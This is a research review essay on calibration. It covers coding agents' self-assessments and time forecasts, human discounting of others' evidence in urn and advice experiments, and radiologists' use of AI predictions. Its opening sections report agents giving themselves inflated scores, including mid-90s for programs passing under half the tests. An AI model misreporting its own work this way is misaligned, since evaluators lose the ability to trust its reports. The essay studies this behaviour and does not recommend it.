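Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected self-scores from newer agents in preliminary experiments on the program-copying tasks of ProgramBench. Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both overrated their work by an average of 20 points. Claude's programs passed 65% of the hidden tests and GPT-5.5's passed 61%, which implies average self-scores between 80 and 85. The self-scores correlated only weakly with the test results, and both agents gave high scores even to failed programs.

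In the next experiment, two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were asked "How well did you do?" in a new message after they finished the work. Sol consistently overrated itself. On several runs it gave itself a score in the mid-90s when its program had passed fewer than half the tests. Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 for each of two programs that passed 99.5% and 96.7% of the tests.

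It is too early to conclude that Anthropic has fixed overconfidence, because Opus 5 was 96.8% accurate on these tasks and had little room to overrate itself. Even if it had claimed a perfect score every time, it would have been only about 3 points too high on average. Harder tasks might give a different result. The wording of the question may also explain some of the change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, because the earlier prompt asked for a score based on the agent's "own sense of effort". The wording can't explain the difference between Opus 5 and Sol, because both answered the same question.

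The question also did not define the scale. An agent that gives itself 86 might mean that 86% of the tests will pass, or it might be grading the work as good with a few minor flaws. Some of the measured error could come from this ambiguity.

In the worst cases, agents scored their work far too high even though they recognised that it had gone badly. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe two unnamed agents that tried to rebuild php-src, the program that runs PHP code. Both gave themselves about 70, but their programs passed 7% and 14.5% of the tests. Because the agents often gave themselves 80 or more, an evaluator who knew their habits could have read 70 as a warning, but someone who took the number literally would have expected most of the program to work.

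### Estimates of running time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.6 Sol and the two newest agents in AgentTime, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to forecast their own running time on 222 tasks. They then measured the running time in separate runs with no time limit. The forecasts did not cover the quality of the agents' work.

The AI systems usually overestimated how long their tasks would take. Sol's forecasts were too long 83% of the time, Astra's 66% and Fable's 63%. The typical error was a factor of 3.8 for Sol, 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

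These forecasts were at least longer for longer tasks. Sol's were about three times too long on both short and long tasks, so dividing them by three would remove most of the bias.

An earlier test showed that a model's average forecast can be accurate even when the model can't tell long tasks from short ones. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most ProgramBench tasks. When the actual time doubled, Opus 4.8's forecasts rose by only about 18% and GPT-5.5's by about 14%. Opus 4.8's average forecast of 99 minutes was still close to its average running time of 85, because it happened to work for about as long as it usually guessed. GPT-5.5's average forecast was much further off, at 72 minutes against 17.5.

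Agents were much better at estimating how long a finished job had taken if they could still see clues such as timestamps. With those clues, Sol's typical error was only 7%. When the researchers removed the clues and the record of its hidden reasoning, its estimates were off by a factor of 5.4. Fable's and Astra's were off by a factor of about 2.6. Much of the error for Sol and Astra came from short quiz questions. On the other tasks, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of 1.7 and Astra's by a factor of 1.4.

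So the agents seem to infer the time from written evidence, much as an outsider would. In an earlier study of 200 runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the number of visible events in the record correlated slightly better with running time (0.91) than the agents' own reports did (0.86). If agents judge quality the same way, their estimates can only be as good as the evidence they have about their work.

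### Why are the estimates too high?

An agent usually lacks the most important evidence about its work because it can't see the hidden tests. Its program may pass all of its own checks and still fail on inputs those checks don't cover. This would explain why agents are poor at telling their successes from their failures, but not why they mostly overestimate their success. When an agent has little evidence about a particular task, the sensible estimate is its usual success rate. Gemini estimated 77%, although its usual rate was 22%.

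Perhaps the agents don't know their usual success rate. The experiment with paid work offers some evidence on this, because the models saw the results of the tasks they accepted. Several lowered their estimates, but none lowered them enough. None of the four papers directly examines the role of the hidden tests, for instance by showing agents some of them and checking whether the estimates improve.

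Another explanation is that a system judges its work by the same reasoning that produced it. If an agent misreads the specification, it will write the wrong program and then check it against the same misreading. Kaddour and colleagues similarly suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer. One of their tasks was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the model estimated a 45% chance of success, because the exact name of the setting would be hard to know without looking it up. After reading a patch whose logic seemed sound, it estimated an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

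The evidence for anchoring is suggestive at best. Estimates made before the work discriminated slightly better, which fits the idea, as does the drop in reviewers' confidence when the prompt told them to look for bugs. But GPT's confidence fell by about as much on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points), so the new prompt lowered its confidence without making it better at telling them apart. Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell more on bad patches than on good ones, though the difference was not statistically significant.

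Each of these reviewers was a fresh instance that saw the task, the code and the finished patch, but not the original agent's reasoning. If shared reasoning is the cause, the same model must tend to repeat its mistakes even when it starts from scratch.

Kaddour and colleagues also used 25 tasks to test whether models favour their own work. GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT did solve more of the full set of tasks. Each model was overconfident about the other's patches as well as its own, so self-preference can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

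Barkan and colleagues also checked whether stated confidence is related to how a model assesses a task, using the decisions in their paid-work experiment. Almost all of each model's choices fitted a simple rule of accepting work when the stated chance of success was above a certain threshold and declining it otherwise. This suggests that the stated chances have some connection to the models' assessments, though it doesn't prove that they reflect an inner belief. It also suggests that the models chose badly mainly because their estimates were too high.

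The same researchers expected reasoning models to do better, since training on long chains of reasoning might teach a model to notice and correct its errors. On the SWE-bench tasks, reasoning models were about as overconfident as the others or more so, and they were no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. The four papers do not establish whether a stage of training causes the overconfidence.

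Faulty tests could inflate the measured gap by failing correct patches, but they are unlikely to explain the largest gaps. Gemini's estimate of 77% would have been right only if the tests had rejected about 70% of its correct patches.

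## Do people discount information because someone else found it?

People tend to give evidence less weight when someone else found it, even when it is as good as their own. The most direct tests are in *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026), in which pairs of people drew coloured balls from the same urn and then guessed what it contained. Their guesses usually responded much less to their partner's draws than to their own. All the partners were human, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to AI systems.

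An evaluator often has good reason to discount a coding agent's estimate, because such estimates tend to be too high and differ little between good and bad work. A ball drawn from an urn has neither problem, so if people still discount a ball that someone else drew, the quality of the evidence can't be the reason.

### The urn task

The urn held 20 balls. A computer chose how many were red, from 4 to 16 with equal probability, and participants had to guess the number. They based their guesses on two sets of draws, each of 1, 5 or 9 balls, with each ball put back before the next was drawn. In some rounds a participant made both sets of draws, and in others a partner made one of them.

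A red ball is equally strong evidence no matter who draws it. The two sets were also independent, so a participant using Bayes' rule would give each its full weight.

In the first two experiments, an exact guess earned each partner 105 rupees (about $1.50), and every ball of error cost 15 rupees. These were substantial sums for participants, who typically made about 350 rupees a day. The researchers picked one of the pair's guesses at random and paid both partners equally for it, so nobody could gain by hiding their draws or ignoring their partner's.

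Conlon and colleagues measured the response to each source with a regression:

guess = α + β_own × (own net red draws) + β_partner × (partner's net red draws) + error.

Net red draws are the number of red balls minus the number of white balls, so four red and one white give 3. If people treat both sources alike, the two coefficients should be equal.

Participants tended to give more weight to whatever they saw second, which could distort this comparison. In the first experiment, the partner's draws always came second, so the researchers compared them with the participant's own second set from rounds in which the participant drew both sets.

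Net red draws are a crude summary because one red ball and a set of five red and four white balls both count as 1. Conlon and colleagues also fitted a model that uses every draw. It multiplies the log-likelihood of each set of draws by a weight, and weights of 1 on both sets give Bayes' rule.

### How much people discounted their partner's draws

The first experiment paired 500 adults with strangers in Chennai, India, in 2019. When participants made both sets of draws themselves, each net red ball in the second set raised their guess by 0.52 balls. When their partner made the second set and the two could talk about it, each net red ball raised their guess by 0.24 balls, or 54% less.

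Participants discounted their partner's draws even when they knew exactly what those draws were. The partners may not have told each other enough in their discussions, which lasted 48 seconds on average, and in 17% of them the partners shared no information. In another round, the experimenter therefore told each participant exactly what the partner had drawn. The response to the partner's draws fell further, to 0.07, which is 87% less than the response to their own draws and not distinguishable from zero. After the pair had then discussed the draws, it rose to 0.28, still 46% less than for their own.

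Suppose the second set contains four red balls and one white. On average, participants would raise their guess by about 1.6 balls if they drew the set themselves, by 0.7 if they learned of it in a discussion, and by 0.2 if they only heard it from the experimenter.

Discounting their partner's draws cost participants money. Each extra ball in their own second set added 3.31 rupees to their expected earnings, while each extra ball their partner drew added only 0.57 rupees after a discussion. The best guess would have moved by about 0.72 balls per net red draw. Participants moved their guesses by less than that in response to their own second set, and by even less in response to their partner's draws.

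The second experiment, in early 2020, had 292 participants in Chennai. In its most demanding test, both partners were in the same booth and watched each other draw. Conlon and colleagues had expected people to respond equally to both sets of draws in this setting, but they still responded 41% less to their partner's draws than to their own.

The third experiment moved online, with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States. They clicked on a virtual urn to make their own draws and read a summary of their partner's draws. The gap was smaller, at 17%. The table gives the results of all three experiments.

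| Experiment | How people learned the partner's draws | Response to own draws | Response to partner's draws | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discussion | 0.52 | 0.24 | 54% |
| 1 | Experimenter's report | 0.52 | 0.07 | 87% |
| 1 | Report, then discussion | 0.52 | 0.28 | 46% |
| 2 | Discussion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 87% |
| 2 | Experimenter's report | 0.59 | 0.25 | 58% |
| 2 | Report, one draw at a time | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% (not significant) |
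| 2 | Report, with no earlier guess | 0.58 | 0.34 | 43% (not significant) |
| 2 | Report before own draws | 0.74 | 0.34 | 53% |
| 2 | Watching the partner draw | 0.63 | 0.37 | 41% |
| 3 | Written summary | 0.52 | 0.43 | 17% |
| 3 | Animation of each draw | 0.53 | 0.42 | 19% |
| 3 | Animation, no clicking for own draws | 0.48 | 0.46 | 4% (not significant) |

The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 84% for the 54% in the first row. For the 41% in the booth, the interval is from almost zero to about 80%, partly because the pandemic stopped the second experiment well short of its planned 800 participants. The online estimate of 17% is the most precise, with an interval of roughly 10% to 25%.

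It is unclear why the online gap was so much smaller. The online participants averaged about 15 years of education, against 8 or 9 in Chennai, but within each experiment, less educated participants did not show a larger gap. Conlon and colleagues suggest that an unseen partner may not have felt like another person, and that clicking may be less engaging than reaching into an urn.

### Rival explanations

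Poor communication can't explain the gap, because it persisted when the experimenter reported the draws. Participants in the booth saw the balls for themselves, so they didn't have to trust the experimenter. Doubts about the partner's competence shouldn't matter either, since drawing a ball takes no skill.

In a further round of the first experiment, the experimenter reported the partner's guess and the number of draws behind it, but not the draws themselves. Participants responded 85% less to their partner's evidence in this round. This treatment is the closest to an AI system's self-reported estimate, which is also a conclusion rather than raw evidence. But it is harder to call the discounting a mistake here, because a guess contains less information than the draws and the partner may have lacked the competence to guess well.

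How the draws were shown had little effect. In the online experiment, the gap was 19% rather than 17% for participants who saw their partner's draws in the same ball-by-ball animation as their own.

People might also be defending a guess they have already made. The second experiment tested this by not asking for a first guess. A gap of 43% remained, but there were too few participants to rule out chance. The online experiment gives stronger evidence. Half the participants saw their partner's draws first and had to guess before making any draws of their own. Their guesses responded 17% less to their partner's draws than other participants' first guesses responded to their own draws. So people discounted a partner's evidence even when they had no evidence or opinion of their own.

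Competition could also have explained the gap, because some people may enjoy guessing well when their partner guesses badly. But the gap did not shrink when the researchers told some online participants that their partner would not be guessing. The researchers also raised payments by 50% in some rounds of the second experiment and doubled them for half of the online participants, but neither increase changed the gap significantly.

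Forgetting is harder to rule out as an explanation for some of the gap. After the last online round, 60% of participants correctly recalled their own draws and 55% recalled their partner's. Those who recalled both sets perfectly still responded 9% less to their partner's draws than to their own, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). They were also a selected group who may have paid more attention throughout. In the second experiment, 80% of participants remembered how many red balls they had drawn, and 70% remembered how many their partner had drawn in front of them. To find out how much forgetting contributes, researchers would have to change what people remember, for example by leaving both sets of draws on the screen.

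Most participants seemed unaware that they were discounting their partner's information. In the online experiment, 77% said they had treated both sources the same, yet this group responded 15% less to their partner's draws than to their own. If evaluators are similar, asking them whether they gave an agent's evidence fair weight won't reveal much.

### Does active involvement explain the gap?

The gap may arise because participants click to produce their own draws. In the version of the online task in the table's last row, they did not click. Both sets of draws appeared in the same animation, and only a label showed whose marble it was. The gap fell to 4%, which was not distinguishable from zero and was significantly smaller than in either version with clicking.

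Conlon and colleagues conclude that taking an action to get information makes people respond to it more, probably because the action draws their attention to it. The action was a click, which did not change the value of the evidence. The gap in recall was also smaller when people did not click, at 3 percentage points rather than 5 to 8, which fits this explanation.

The evidence that the gap disappeared is weaker than the evidence that it shrank. The data are also consistent with a gap of about 10%. In the model that uses every draw, participants in the condition without clicking still gave their partner's evidence significantly less weight than their own (0.36 against 0.46). With clicking and the written summary, the weights were 0.34 and 0.49. All four weights are far below the correct weight of 1, so online participants underused the evidence, whoever had drawn it.

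The researchers didn't test whether people give their partner's draws more weight when they click to reveal those draws themselves. If the act of clicking is what matters, people should do so, and that would suggest an easy way to reduce the discounting.

### Husbands and wives

The relationship between the partners can also matter. In *Learning in the Household*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) gave the urn task to 400 married couples at the same laboratory in Chennai. Husbands responded 46% less to their wives' draws than to their own, while wives responded 10% less to their husbands' draws, a difference that was not statistically significant.

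Even when the experimenter told husbands what their wives had drawn, they responded 83% less to those draws than to their own, so a failure to ask doesn't fully explain the gap. The husbands also didn't think their wives were worse at the task. When asked to predict earnings, men correctly expected their wives to do as well as they would, while women wrongly expected their husbands to do better.

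Among the strangers in the first experiment, men and women both discounted their partner's draws by about half. So husbands treated their wives' draws much as they would a stranger's, while wives discounted their husbands' draws less. Conlon and colleagues suggest that norms of deference may explain this. In couples where the husband made more of the household's decisions, his draws had more influence relative to hers after a discussion, though this is only a correlation.

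These results suggest that active involvement is not the whole explanation. Women took no part in their partner's draws, whether the partner was their husband or a stranger, but they gave a husband's draws nearly full weight. People's attitude to the source can apparently offset any effect of making the draws themselves. Couples and strangers were separate samples, so the women may have differed in other ways, although adjusting for age, earnings, confidence and similar characteristics did not remove the difference in how they treated the draws.

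Couples also had to agree on a joint guess, in which they gave the husband's and wife's draws about equal weight. Many husbands then went back to discounting their wives' draws when they guessed in private.

### Older research on advice

Psychologists had studied a similar pattern for decades, mostly with opinions instead of raw evidence. In a typical study, a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the person moves:

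weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate).

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) give the example of someone who first estimates 150, hears an adviser say 163 and settles on 155. The person moved 5 of the 13 units toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 5/13, or 0.38. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. If the adviser is as accurate as the person and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5. Himmelstein and Budescu put the usual average between 0.2 and 0.3.

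That average can be misleading, because people often choose between the two estimates instead of combining them. If seven people in ten ignored the adviser and three adopted the advice completely, the average would be 0.3 even though nobody had combined the estimates. The journal article *Seeking advice* notes that averaging the estimates is usually the most successful strategy, but that people do it only in some cases.

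In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called people's tendency to give advice less weight than their own opinion egocentric discounting. In three studies they measured how much weight people gave to advice, and in a fourth they measured how much people would pay for it. They attributed the discounting to the fact that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's.

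This explanation makes sense for a bare number, because an evaluator who sees only that an agent rated its program at 80 doesn't know what the agent checked. But it can't explain the urn results, because someone who hears that the partner drew three red balls and two white knows everything the partner knew. In ordinary advice, the missing reasons may add to the discount without being its only cause.

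Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people quickly formed opinions of advisers and revised those opinions unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

A low weight of advice isn't necessarily a mistake. In the patch example, the correct move from 30% to 39% after a rating of 90% is a weight of only 0.15. Someone with a high weight can also be using the advice too little. Suppose two calibrated and independent sources estimate 70% and 80% for a claim that started at even odds. Together they justify about 90%, so a person who began at 70% should have a weight of about 2. Someone who adopted the adviser's 80% would have a weight of only 1, which is too low.

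According to *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on the subject, it is often unclear how much weight people should have given the advice in an experiment. Yaniv and Kleinberger's work is cited as an exception, where researchers can determine the correct weight, and people gave advice less than that. A later chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, accepts that participants in such experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but argues that discounting may be a sensible habit in everyday life, where trusting people too much can be very harmful. The urn experiments can't rule out such a habit, but they do show that people discounted information even when they had nothing to guard against.

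Economists have studied a related question in which people see others' choices rather than their advice. In an information cascade experiment, participants take turns guessing which of two states is true. Each has a private clue and can see what earlier participants chose, but not their clues. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments. The average player went against her own clue only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although switching was the better choice at any odds above 1 to 1. Most players stuck with their own clue when they should have followed others.

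Later work suggests that the bias is real, but smaller and less costly than he estimated. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on his paper, point out that he had estimated the reliability of the clues from the data, although the true values were public. They simulated players who held correct beliefs but made some random errors, and found that his method made even these players look biased. They then used the true values on a very similar collection of 30,683 decisions. By this measure, people switched when the chance that their clue was wrong reached 61%, instead of 68%. When following others was the better choice, they did so 60% of the time, instead of 44%, and earned 87% of what they could have.

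Cascade experiments can't show why people stick with their own clue. Someone who sees three others choose the same option has to work out what clues they had and whether the later ones copied the first, and may reasonably suspect that some of them made mistakes. Conlon and colleagues reanalysed a 2005 internet experiment in which some participants could see the earlier players' clues as well as their choices. Even when the total evidence was the same, people were much more likely to choose the option that their own clue favoured. But participants always received their own clue last, so its position could explain the result. The online urn experiment avoided this by randomising the order.

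### Would people treat an AI partner the same way?

No one appears to have published a version of the urn experiment with an AI partner. Conlon and colleagues speculate that the same tendency may help explain why decision-makers, including radiologists, underuse AI predictions.

Their results support conflicting predictions about an AI partner. The gap was smallest online, where the partner was just a label, and most AI output also reaches people on a screen, so people may discount it only slightly. But an evaluator who writes and runs her own tests does far more than click a button. If effort makes people give their own evidence more weight, she may discount the agent's evidence more than the online participants discounted their partner's. It is also unclear whether an evaluator who started the agent herself would see its results as her own evidence or the agent's.

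The harm from discounting would depend on how strong the agent's evidence is. In the online experiment with the written summary, participants put 31% less weight on their partner's evidence than on their own, as estimated by the model that uses every draw. If the evaluator in the patch example gave the agent's evidence 31% less weight, she would reach 36% instead of 39%, which would rarely change her decision. If the agent's statement had a likelihood ratio of 9, the same discount would lead her to 66% instead of 79%.

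A direct test could keep the urn and tell some participants that an AI system had made the other draws, and tell the rest that a human partner had. Without the second group, researchers couldn't distinguish distrust of AI from the discount that people apply to anyone else's evidence.

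## Do experts give AI predictions too little weight?

Radiologists probably do, but estimates of the size of the shortfall vary widely. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions about 30% of the weight they gave their own readings, although the system was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent evidence, even though the predictions and their own readings were based on the same X-ray. This double counting can explain why the predictions made their readings worse in some cases, which underweighting alone cannot explain.

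### The radiology experiment

The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. They saw each X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

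The AI system was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each of several conditions. It had no access to the clinical history, unlike the radiologists who saw it. CheXpert is much older and narrower than the language models that write and test code.

For each condition, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present, then decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormality in the heart or the centre of the chest).

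Five chest specialists set the standard for correct answers. Each had at least ten years of experience and read all 324 cases with the clinical history. The researchers counted a condition as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the specialists.

To measure how much weight radiologists gave the AI predictions, the researchers needed the same radiologist to read the same patient's X-ray with and without them. But a radiologist who reads an X-ray twice may remember it, so the researchers used three experimental designs.

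| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Use of AI predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | Fifteen different patients in each of the four conditions |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without AI predictions, then with them |

Design 1 avoids the memory problem, but no radiologist reads the same patient both with and without the AI prediction. In Design 2, the two-week gap seems to have worked, because AI predictions from an earlier session did not shift later readings towards them. Design 3 doesn't depend on forgetting, but it can't separate the effect of the AI predictions from the effect of a second look.

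### Average accuracy did not improve

The AI system had an AUROC of 0.85 on the two main findings, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. It outperformed 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the radiologists' readings and the AI predictions reached 0.88, so each source contained some information the other lacked.

Seeing the AI predictions reduced the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the system's by 18%, but it did not reduce the radiologists' average error. Error here is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' answer, which counts as 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is absent. With only the X-ray, the average error was 0.226. The AI predictions changed it by +0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, while the clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. Readings also took about 4% longer with the AI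 predictions.

The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The predictions helped when they were close to zero, meaning the system was confident the condition was absent, and hurt when they were in the middle of the range. Too few predictions were above 80% to say much about their effect. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but hurt those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

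Some of the apparent harm could come from how the researchers measured error. Suppose 20% of a group of similar patients have a condition. A radiologist who says 5% for all of them has an average error of 0.23, while one who correctly says 20% has an average error of 0.32. An uncertain AI prediction that rightly made an overconfident radiologist less sure could therefore count as harmful. But radiologists also made more wrong treatment decisions when the predictions were uncertain, and the researchers calculate that using the predictions ideally would have reduced average error on the same measure.

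### How much weight did the radiologists give the AI?

Agarwal and colleagues describe a radiologist's final estimate with two weights:

final log-odds = b × (log-likelihood ratio of the AI prediction) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading).

Under Bayes' rule, the weight on the AI's prediction (b) and the weight on the radiologist's own reading (d) are both 1, provided that the likelihood ratio measures only what the prediction adds to the reading. Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, and automation bias means that b is larger. If b and d are equal but below 1, the radiologist underweights both sources equally.

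The researchers estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists in Designs 2 and 3, who had read every patient's X-rays with and without AI. They took each radiologist's own log-odds from the reading without AI. Radiologists don't always give the same number when they read an X-ray twice, so the researchers used other radiologists' readings of the same case to correct for this noise. They estimated the strength of each AI prediction from how it related to the specialists' answers.

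In the best-fitting version of the model, the weight on the AI's evidence (b) was 0.26, with a standard error of 0.02, and the weight on the radiologist's own evidence (d) was 0.88, with a standard error of 0.01. Radiologists therefore gave the AI's evidence about 30% of the weight they gave their own.

In the patch example, the evaluator starts at 30% and the agent's rating has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If she used a weight of 0.26 for the rating and kept d at 1, her log-odds would be

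−0.85 + 0.26 × 0.41 = −0.74,

which is a probability of 32%, when the correct answer is 39%. The mistake grows with the strength of the evidence. A rating with a likelihood ratio of 9 should take her to 79%, but at this weight it would take her only to 43%.

Setting d to 0.88 would bring her estimate to 35% without giving the rating more weight. A d below 1 pulls every estimate towards 50%, and this value would move hers from 30% to 32% even if the rating contained no information.

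The radiologist and the AI system used the same X-ray, so their evidence overlaps, but this doesn't justify weights as unequal as 0.26 and 0.88. The earlier formula for partly overlapping evidence gives equally capable sources the same weight at any level of overlap. By that formula, weights of 0.26 and 0.88 would be correct if the human already had 84% of the AI system's cues and were nearly twice as capable as the system, but this system was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

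### Why neglect alone does no harm

Someone whose only mistake is giving an AI system too little weight can miss out on its benefits, but her decisions won't be worse than they would be without it. Suppose the evaluator releases any patch that she thinks is at least 35% likely to be correct. Before seeing the rating, she puts this patch at 30%, so she would hold it back. The rating should raise her estimate to 39%, and she would then release the patch. But with a weight of 0.26, her estimate rises only to 32%, so she still holds it back, as she would have without the rating.

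With the stronger rating, she would estimate 43% and release the patch, which is also the right decision at the correct estimate of 79%. Her estimate always moves in the right direction but stops short of the correct one, so whenever it crosses the threshold, the correct estimate does too.

The same protection doesn't apply to automation bias. If she gave the weaker rating a weight of 2, she would reach 49% and, with a release threshold of 45%, release a patch she should have held back.

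Agarwal and colleagues prove that neglect is harmless only for d = 1. They consider their estimate of 0.88 close enough, but a d below 1 can do some harm. The median radiologist's decisions implied that a missed condition was about twice as bad as a false alarm, so follow-up is worth recommending once the probability of a condition reaches about 33%. With a d of 0.88, a radiologist who put that probability at 32% would move to 34% and recommend follow-up, even if the AI prediction had added nothing. Such errors affect only cases close to the threshold.

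### How double counting does harm

Signal dependence neglect can push an estimate in the wrong direction. In about 15% of the experiment's readings, the specialists judged the finding in question to be present. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of an opacity at 40%, while the AI system gives 30%. The AI's estimate is twice the usual rate, so if it is calibrated, it has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. A radiologist who treated it as independent evidence and gave it full weight would raise their own estimate from 40% to 62%.

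But the system's prediction is based on the same shadow. If it usually gives about 50% to X-rays with a shadow like this one, a prediction of 30% suggests that the shadow is less worrying than it looks, and the radiologist should probably go below 40%. If she gave the prediction a weight of only 0.26, her mistake would be smaller, but she would still move up, to 46%.

When the AI prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities on average with the prediction than without it. Using the information correctly would have lowered their estimates. A model with automation neglect but no double counting predicts a smaller drop. Of the models the researchers compared, only the one in which radiologists treat the prediction as independent predicts the rise.

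Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI prediction as independent and gave it full weight. The table shows how much the AI predictions changed each group's average error, in hundredths. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Effect of treating the prediction as independent | Share of readings | Observed change | Ideal use | Neglect only | Neglect and double counting |
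|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, but no further than is justified | 25% | −9.5 | −20.8 | −14.3 | −1.8 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52% | +3.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 | −8.5 | −6.0 | +2.3 |

The observed gains and losses nearly cancel out, so average accuracy did not change. In the last row, the AI predictions made readings worse, which only the model with double counting predicts.

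This model predicts the right direction in every row, but often the wrong size. In the first group, it predicts an improvement of 1.8, while the actual improvement was 9.5. The neglect-only model comes closer there. This model also predicts almost no harm in the largest group. The radiologists were probably doing something more complicated than applying two fixed weights.

A formal comparison of the models strongly favoured double counting (p < 0.001 against each alternative). The comparison assumes that the probabilities a radiologist stated without AI capture everything relevant that she and the AI system both took from the image. This assumption is hard to check. If she noticed something that her stated probabilities did not reflect, the researchers' estimate of the correct answer would be slightly off.

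### A general rule for when AI help hurts

Amin and colleagues express the same trade-off in a general form:

benefit of AI help = value of the new information − cost of misusing it.

The value of the new information is how much it would reduce an ideal user's average error. The loss from misuse is the average gap between the ideal user's answer and the person's actual answer. AI help does harm when the loss is larger than the value. This holds for squared error and a family of related measures, whatever mistake the person makes.

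For example, suppose someone is estimating a quantity that varies from case to case with a variance of 1, and her own evidence reduces her average squared error to 0.50. An AI system has half as much evidence as she does, and she already has three quarters of the system's evidence. If she used the system's estimate perfectly, her error would fall to 0.49. If she treated it as independent of her own evidence and gave it full weight, her error would rise to 0.52, which is worse than if she had ignored the system.

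This kind of double counting does harm when the overlap is more than half and the AI system is weak enough, which are much the same conditions as for yes-or-no questions. In the example, a system with as much evidence as the person would leave her error at 0.50, and a stronger one would reduce it.

Their model assumes that people give the AI system full weight apart from the double counting. The radiologists gave it much less, which should limit the harm from double counting, because someone who barely adjusts their estimate towards a prediction can't count the shared evidence twice. Persuading radiologists to give AI predictions more weight without teaching them to allow for the shared evidence could therefore make some of their readings worse.

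### Is specialist opinion a fair standard?

The claim that the radiologists underused a better source depends on the five specialists' judgments being accurate. The specialists could share mistakes, so an AI system that agrees with them could still be wrong about the patient. Agarwal and colleagues reply that most chest conditions have no definitive test. Where a test exists, doctors order it mainly for patients who already look ill, so its results would not come from a representative sample. They also argue that patients are likely to benefit from diagnoses closer to the consensus of several experienced specialists.

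However, the AI system's measured accuracy depends on which experts set the standard. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists under the specialists' standard, but only 43% to 48% when the standard was the average reading of the other participants. The participants may share errors that the specialists avoid. But if the participants' average is the better standard, the AI system was about as good as a typical radiologist, and the case for giving it more weight is weaker. Even then, it would deserve far more than 30% of the weight of the radiologist's own reading.

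The effect of AI help on average error also depended on the standard. It ranged from a reduction of 0.006, when the researchers used the specialists' average probability directly, to an increase of 0.019, when the standard came from other participants who had seen only the X-ray. AI help had no large average benefit under any of the standards. Confident predictions helped and uncertain ones did harm, and this pattern was broadly similar under all of them.

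### How large is the neglect?

The estimate of 0.26 uses the radiologists' probabilities as they reported them. In an appendix, the researchers recalibrated these probabilities against the specialists' answers. The model with double counting was still the best, but b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. By these estimates, radiologists gave the AI's evidence only 6% less weight than their own, compared with 70% less in the main estimate.

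If both weights are about 0.6, the radiologists' main problem would be that they draw conclusions that are too weak from all their evidence, rather than that they undervalue the AI system in particular. The online participants in the urn experiment by Conlon and colleagues also gave too little weight to every draw, including their own. Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as robust to recalibration, which is fair for the double counting, but the size of the automation neglect is much less certain.

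The researchers registered the experiment in advance but not the comparison of models, which left more room for choices that happen to favour one model. As a check, they repeated the comparison on the full set of findings in their registered plan. The model with double counting again performed best, with a b of 0.26 and a d of 1.07. The original estimates, 0.26 and 0.88, came from a different statistical method.

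The radiologists in the study lowered their estimates when the AI system was confident that a condition was absent. This rules out the possibility, which the researchers also considered, that they revise their estimates only upwards, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed condition.

### Wrong beliefs or wrong updating?

A radiologist who believes an AI system is unreliable should give it little weight. If she is wrong about the system, her reasoning from that belief could still be sound. Agarwal and colleagues say they can't tell a mistaken belief like hers apart from faulty updating. The difference matters in practice because someone with wrong beliefs may only need to see the system's record, while someone who updates badly may need help with the calculation.

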